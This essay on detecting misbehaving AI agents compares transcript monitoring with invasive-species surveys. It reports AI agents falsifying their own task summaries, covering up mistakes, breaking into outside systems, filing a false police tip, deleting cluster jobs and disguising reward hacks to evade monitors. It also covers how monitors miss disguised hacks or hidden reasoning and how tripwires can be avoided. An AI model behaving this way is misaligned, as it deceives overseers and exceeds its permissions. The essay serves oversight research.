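An agent can't easily falsify a cloud company's bill, because the company measures the use of its own processors and wants to be paid for it. Billing records are therefore one of the best ways to find an unauthorised copy of a model. They are much less useful when an authorised agent misbehaves. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 mostly used computing power that their developers had provided for tests, so the bills would probably have looked normal.

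Logs can reveal what an authorised agent does if something other than the agent writes them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes models that altered the summaries they used to continue long tasks. In one case, OpenAI counted 27 such edits by an unreleased model, and in another, a model covered up mistakes. An agent's summary of its own actions is therefore weak evidence. Records of network connections kept by a separate machine are much better evidence, although they can miss activity that takes another route.

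Affected outsiders meet the test of independence well because they run different systems and usually have no reason to protect the developer. But they see only what reaches them, and they may not understand it. Volunteers who search the web are just as independent, but an agent can evade them more easily by writing privately or by not repeating phrases.

Billing records are best for finding agents that should not be running, and outside logs for watching authorized agents. Reports from outsiders are a useful check on both, particularly when the developer has not looked at its own records.

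### What developers have changed since July

In its August plan, OpenAI set out to monitor the reasoning and actions of all its agents that can use tools, including those in training and testing. It is also placing separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider group of machines, so an agent that gets past one still faces another. Other additions include tripwires, which are decoys that a legitimate job should have no reason to touch. Tripwires do not depend on what an agent writes about itself, but an agent that recognises one can avoid it.

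OpenAI also checked whether safeguards from its products would have helped. In preliminary experiments, a model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

By the end of August, Anthropic had built a system that monitors high-risk tests as they run. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had also extended its after-the-fact review of transcripts to most other internal work by its most capable agents.

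In October, after finding the false police tip and other unintended actions, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could show that its safeguards were reliable. It moved some public tests offline and abandoned others. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, new blocking tools stopped every reported case when Anthropic tried them. As with a list of known species, success against known cases is weaker evidence of success against new ones. Cutting off internet access does not require predicting what the next case will look like.

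Training can weaken monitoring if models learn to evade it. Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning, which could teach them to hide what they were doing. It has since added technical protections against this. It also adapted its monitoring system for use in training, to avoid giving models a reason to evade it.

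Written reasoning is also limited as evidence because, as Anthropic notes, models do not always write down everything they are thinking. Anthropic adds that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance. Examining a model's internal activity does not yet make up for these limits. When Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, it found only weak evidence that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state. Records from outside the agent are therefore more important.

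### Who has to act on a detection?

Fisheries managers in Chicago could send crews with nets or poison if carp DNA turned up at the same place in two or more consecutive surveys. Schultz and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2012 the managers ordered 11 such responses, which took about 11,330 hours of work and caught no bighead or silver carp. In 2013 the managers stopped using environmental DNA to trigger these responses.

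It isn't clear that the alarms were false. A few carp could have escaped the nets, or the DNA could have arrived in bird droppings, on barges or through sewers. Crews may also have come too late to catch the fish. According to another *ECALS Milestone Report*, about a tenth of the DNA remains after ten days and 1.4 per cent after thirty, so a sensitive test might detect a fish that left weeks earlier.

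The same difficulty arose in autumn 2019, when a record number of samples near Lake Michigan tested positive. Undark's *Even with DNA Detection, Asian Carp Continue to Evade Scientists* reports that crews searched 331 sites and caught more than 2,000 fish, none of them Asian carp. The laboratory results took three weeks and cold weather then delayed the fishing, so the final searches took place about a month and a half after the sampling. Christopher Jerde, who led the 2011 study, said such late searches fail mainly because the fish move in the meantime.

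AI agents can act much faster than carp, which leaves less time to respond. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

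This rule changes what happens when staff are unsure. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found agents using the message board and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they should have paused it because the alert was real. But the rule is OpenAI's own, and no outsider checks whether staff follow it.

Rules on reporting incidents serve a different purpose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose unintended behaviour. Any employee can report a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to investigate further. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, one of the first cases the company disclosed dated from about 11 months earlier, in October 2025. Disclosure that late can help other developers look for the same problem but cannot stop the original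 incident.

One company's disclosure can still help another find its own incidents. Anthropic began searching its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it published its first three incidents nine days after that disclosure. Without the disclosure, the transcripts of those incidents might have stayed unread for much longer.

Under voluntary reporting, the company decides which incidents count as reportable. The Business Times reports that OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident because it considered it neither a security incident nor very different from behaviour it had already reported. Legal reporting duties could limit that discretion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Europe's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents, and that OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require prompt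 notice when a model gets around security controls.

The article also points out that such duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that searches 481 million transcripts may have to make embarrassing admissions that it could have avoided by never searching. A reporting duty would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep logs and review them.

### Would more alarms just mean more false ones?

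Real incidents are rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a million transcripts contain ten real incidents, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the incidents and 1 per cent of the harmless transcripts. It will find nine incidents and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

A second check of the flagged transcripts helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. The figures in the table are for checks that are all equally accurate.

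| Checks that flag the transcript | Real incidents | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Two | 8.1 | 100 | About 1 in 13 |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | About 7 in 8 |

Each extra check removes almost all of the remaining false alarms but also discards a tenth of the remaining real incidents. A second check that tended to make the same mistakes as the first would remove far fewer false alarms, so two monitors that use different kinds of evidence are more useful than two versions of the same monitor.

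How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. After two checks, a developer that paused a test at every alarm would make about 12 unnecessary pauses for each necessary one. This is worthwhile if a necessary pause prevents more than about 12 times the harm that an unnecessary one does. Pausing a test usually wastes some time and computing power, and staff can restart it. Poisoning a lake kills its fish, and closing Chicago's canal locks, as Michigan demanded in court after the carp findings, could have devastated the city's shipping industry. AI developers can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence than the fisheries managers could.

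They still have to keep the number of alarms manageable, because people who see many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments, which left those environments in use too long. At 30 minutes per alarm, staff in the example would need about 5,000 hours after one check and 54 hours after two.

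## When does finding nothing show that nothing is there?

Biologists who catch no snakes have to decide whether the snakes are absent or the search missed them. A developer whose monitor raises no alarm must make the same judgment about hidden behavior by an AI agent. The answer depends on how likely the search was to find the target if it was there, and on how likely the target was to be there before anyone searched.

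### How much an empty search proves

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 similar lakes, half hold an invasive snail. Biologists conduct five independent surveys of each lake, each with a sensitivity of 0.3. Where the snail is present, the probability that all five surveys miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. The biologists therefore find nothing in about 84 of the 500 lakes that hold the snail, and nothing in the 500 that don't. Of these 584 lakes, 84 hold the snail, so five surveys that find nothing lower the probability that it is present in a lake from 50 per cent to about 14 per cent.

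In general, if π is the probability of presence before the search and S is the sensitivity of the whole search, the probability of presence after finding nothing is

π(1 − S)/(1 − πS)

The numerator is the probability that the target is there and the search misses it. The denominator is the probability that the search finds nothing, either because it misses the target or because the target isn't there. The formula assumes that nobody reports a target that isn't there.

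The starting probability matters a great deal. The same five empty surveys would reduce a 90 per cent probability of presence only to 60 per cent, but a 1 per cent probability to less than 0.2 per cent.

### Why repeating the search has limits

Now suppose that in a fifth of the lakes with the snail, it lives where this kind of survey cannot reach it. The five surveys miss it in all 100 of those lakes and in about 67 of the other 400. The snail then lives in 167 of the 667 lakes with no finds, or 25 per cent.

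| Empty surveys | Probability of presence if surveys can find every population | Probability of presence if a fifth defeat every survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 16.7% |

More surveys gradually eliminate the 67 lakes but never the 100, so the probability cannot fall below 100 in 600, or 16.7 per cent. The surveys also cannot show which column of the table is right, because they find nothing in either case.

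Switching to a different method helps more than repeating the first, even if the new method is no more sensitive. If the biologists followed the first five surveys with five of another kind, also with a sensitivity of 0.3 but able to find the snail in every lake, ten empty surveys would lower the probability that the snail is present to about 5 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if all ten used the first method. Researchers found the young clams in the Adriatic this way, by switching to a finer sieve.

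### The empty search on Rota

In September 2014 a trap by the seaport on Rota, a Pacific island free of snakes, caught a young brown treesnake. It could have been a lone stowaway from Guam or one of a small population. A rapid-response team coordinated by the US Geological Survey went to find out which. The team had responded to sightings and captures on various islands more than 23 times since 2002 and had never confirmed a population.

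During the search, some of the scientists worked out how much searching would be enough. Yackel Adams, Lardner and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*, started from a fenced five-hectare plot on Guam that held 117 marked snakes. Because researchers knew how many snakes were there, they could measure how many the searchers missed. A searcher had a 7 per cent chance of finding any particular snake in one standard unit of effort, which was 5.94 kilometres of walking at night while looking to one side of the path. Researchers repeated the measurement nearly a year and a half later and got almost the same figure.

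Snakes on Rota would probably be harder to find, because the island has more prey and well-fed snakes move less. Yackel Adams and colleagues therefore halved the figure to 3.5 per cent. They had no snakes on Rota to test this assumption on, and they also calculated results for rates down to 1 per cent.

The team walked 639.4 kilometres within 47 hectares around the seaport and found no snakes. If a search finds λ snakes on average, the probability that it finds none is e^(−λ). If there had been one snake for every four hectares, the team would have found 4.59 on average, so it had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. The chance would have been 95 per cent at 0.16 snakes per hectare, or about 7.5 snakes in the whole area.

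The 95 per cent figure means that the search would very probably have succeeded if there had been at least seven or eight snakes, not that the area was 95 per cent certain to be free of them. If the probability of a population that large was 50 per cent before the search, it was about 5 per cent afterwards. If it was 10 per cent before, which is more plausible given more than 23 responses without a confirmed population, it fell to about half a per cent.

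The search was more likely to miss a smaller group. Guam's snakes descend from at most ten founders, and perhaps from a single pregnant female. On the same assumptions, the search had a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten snakes, but only about a one in three chance of finding a lone female. The team also set traps, which would have improved these chances.

The result depends heavily on the 3.5 per cent figure. At 1 per cent, the search would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding a snake only if the area held about 27 of them. The searchers may also have become less attentive because they were finding nothing, although experienced searchers are probably less prone to this. Yackel Adams and colleagues worry less about some snakes being harder to find than others, because the team needed to find only one. A trait that made the whole population harder to find would be more serious,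 as in the lakes where surveys can never reach the snail.

### When to stop looking

Money and staff usually determine when a search ends. Yackel Adams and colleagues give the example of Italian wall lizards that reached Britain in a shipment of stone. A response team caught four in two days, and monthly checks for the next two years found no more. The published account did not explain why two years was enough.

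Surveyors can decide whether to keep looking by comparing the cost of another survey with the damage it is expected to prevent. The survey is worth doing if it costs less than the probability that the population is present, times the survey's sensitivity, times the damage that finding the population now would prevent.

Suppose each survey in the lake example costs $100,000 and an overlooked population would do $5 million of damage. Another survey is then worthwhile if the probability that a population is present is above 6.7 per cent. If surveys can find every population, that probability is 7.6 per cent after seven empty surveys and 5.5 per cent after eight, so the biologists should stop after eight. If the damage were $50 million, they should stop after 15. Ten times the damage justifies only seven more surveys because each empty survey further lowers the probability that a population is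 present.

If the method cannot detect a fifth of populations and the damage is $5 million, then under the same rule the biologists should stop after seven surveys, when there is still a 21 per cent chance that the snail is there. They should stop because another survey of this kind is unlikely to find it, which is a poor reason to declare the lake clear. A survey with a sensitivity of 0.3 would still be worth up to $315,000 if it used a method that could detect every population. Deciding to stop using one method is therefore different from deciding that the target is absent, though agencies that run out of money may be tempted to treat the two decisions as the same.

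The search on Rota would have cost about $10,700 at a hypothetical $100 per unit of effort. That rate is probably too low, since a unit took nearly eight hours, but even ten times as much would be a small fraction of the several million dollars a year that the United States spends inspecting cargo leaving Guam. Another option is to wait and search again later. A growing population becomes easier to find, so the second search would take less work, but any snakes would be better established by then.

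### Searches through transcripts

AI developers have searched far more records than any snake team could, but they seldom know how sensitive their searches are. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three break-ins by the day after it began. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the January break-in, so its sensitivity for that set was zero, however well it covered the rest.

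The wider search that followed found all four known break-ins again, but four cases are too few to show how sensitive it was. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a search catches at least 95 per cent of incidents, a developer would need to test it on 59 representative incidents, and it would have to catch them all.

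When a search finds nothing, that result also applies only to what the searchers were looking for. Anthropic said only that the wider search had found nothing else of "similar or worse severity". A month later, it disclosed milder cases such as the false police tip, Search Engine Journal reported. METR (2026) was careful to say that it had done an "initial scan" of its tests and currently had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

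#### Records that nobody sampled or kept

A monitor that reads only a sample of the traffic can miss an incident even if it makes no mistakes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's report, states that one monitor of Anthropic's internal traffic read a quarter of the significant actions taken by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of another category of tool use and 0.02 per cent of all remaining traffic. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring.

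Sampling catches long incidents more often than short ones. If a monitor samples 0.2 per cent of exchanges, it has a one in 500 chance of sampling an incident of one exchange. If the incident has 500 exchanges and the monitor samples each one independently, the chance that it samples at least one is 63 per cent. But if the monitor recognises only one in a hundred of the incident's exchanges that it reads, the chance of any alarm falls to about 1 per cent.

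Sometimes there is no record to sample. According to the same commentary, for 11 months up to April 2026 Anthropic had no filters for dangerous biology on about 133 million exchanges between its models and the outside workers who rate them. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from logging warnings, so an empty log for that period was no evidence of good behaviour. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse.

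In another case, an agent that the monitoring didn't cover deleted many jobs on one of the company's computing clusters. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against.

The absence of reports from victims is also weak evidence that no intrusion occurred. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that Claude had broken into, neither of the first two it reached had noticed. Hugging Face did notice its intruders, but it is a technology company and hundreds of agents were attacking it at once.

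#### What the outside investigators could rule out

Wijk and colleagues tested part of their search of OpenAI's transcripts by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. This is a good check because the board and the transcripts are separate records. It does not cover agents that never used the board, and the collection largely left those agents out by design.

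Investigators can also have nearly all of the right transcripts and still fail to recognise what is wrong with them. The investigators looked for alterations subtler than the obvious tests they had found and saw none, but said they could not rule them out. Nobody had measured how often their methods would catch a subtle alteration, so we have no value for S in the formula.

Members of the US Congress have pressed Anthropic on a similar point. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that it had asked for evidence other than transcripts, to rule out a model having reasoned its way past a correct conclusion. The request makes sense, since rereading a transcript can reveal little that the transcript leaves out. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That goes a little far, because Anthropic did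 find them by searching its records, although only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

### Planting cases to test the searchers

A direct way to measure sensitivity is to hide something and see whether the searchers find it. Organisers can send searchers into an area with radio-tagged animals without telling them where the animals are. Where marked animals are not available, Yackel Adams and colleagues suggest putting out dummies at random places that only the organisers know.

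Developers can do the same with transcripts of known misconduct. In April 2026 Anthropic described a test of one component of the system that monitors its models during training. The test used examples of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a high score without properly doing the task. For about 90 per cent of the hacks, the monitor caught them often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe problem. It mistook one of the hacks it missed for inefficient tool use, much as people mistake a foreign reed for a native one.

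The main objection is that planted cases may be easier to find than real ones. A dummy snake, for example, stays where someone put it. Staff can plant only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of, and an agent trying to evade a monitor may use others.

Anthropic tried to address this objection by having a model rewrite hacks that the monitor had reliably caught, to make them harder to detect. After one rewrite, the monitor caught the hacks less often, but still often enough to raise a severe alarm for all of them. After repeated rewriting with feedback from the monitor, about 40 per cent of the hacks no longer raised a severe alarm.

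If we treat these results as sensitivities, the monitor catches about 90 per cent of ordinary hacks and about 54 per cent of those that a model has worked hard to disguise. If the probability of misconduct was 10 per cent before the search, finding nothing would lower it to about 1 per cent for ordinary hacks and about 5 per cent for disguised ones. Anthropic considers the disguised hacks an unrealistically hard case because it does not train its models against this monitor. That is a fair point about training, but it is less reassuring for agents that can find out which actions get blocked and tell one another.

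Real incidents can also serve as test cases. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when the transcript included the model's written reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed. A sensitivity measured on transcripts with honest reasoning would have been badly wrong for this one. Even the real incidents available for testing are probably easier to detect than the average incident, because somebody has already found them.

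Planted cases can reveal that a monitor is bad more reliably than they can confirm that it is good. A monitor that misses easy cases will probably miss harder ones, but one that catches all the easy cases may still fail against an agent that conceals its actions. The test should also include the people who review the alarms. If a monitor flags 90 per cent of cases and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags, the overall sensitivity is 72 per cent.

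Sensitivity matters even when a search finds something. In a separate project, Anthropic ran a monitor on about 1,600 transcripts of AI agents doing research and found attempts to cheat in 39. The true number would be about 43 if the monitor caught 90 per cent of these cases, and 78 if it caught half. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that it had caught most of them, because the model's misconduct still tended to appear in its written reasoning.

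### Can finding nothing be a sign of hiding?

A search that finds nothing can never raise the overall probability that something is there. It multiplies the odds of presence by 1 − S, where S is the chance that the search would detect something if it were there. This factor is at most one, and if S is zero, the odds don't change.

Finding nothing can, however, make one kind of presence more likely. In the lakes where no survey can detect a fifth of the populations, the probability that a lake holds an undetectable population rises from 10 to 15 per cent after five empty surveys. It rises only because the surveys have ruled out most of the detectable populations. The probability that the lake holds no snails at all also rises, from 50 to 75 per cent. An empty lake is therefore five times as likely as one with an undetectable population, both before and after the surveys.

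Suspicion of a well-hidden agent therefore has to come from other evidence. In the OpenAI case, the agents' known interest in altering their transcripts is a reason to take subtle tampering seriously. The investigators' failure to find any is slight evidence against it.
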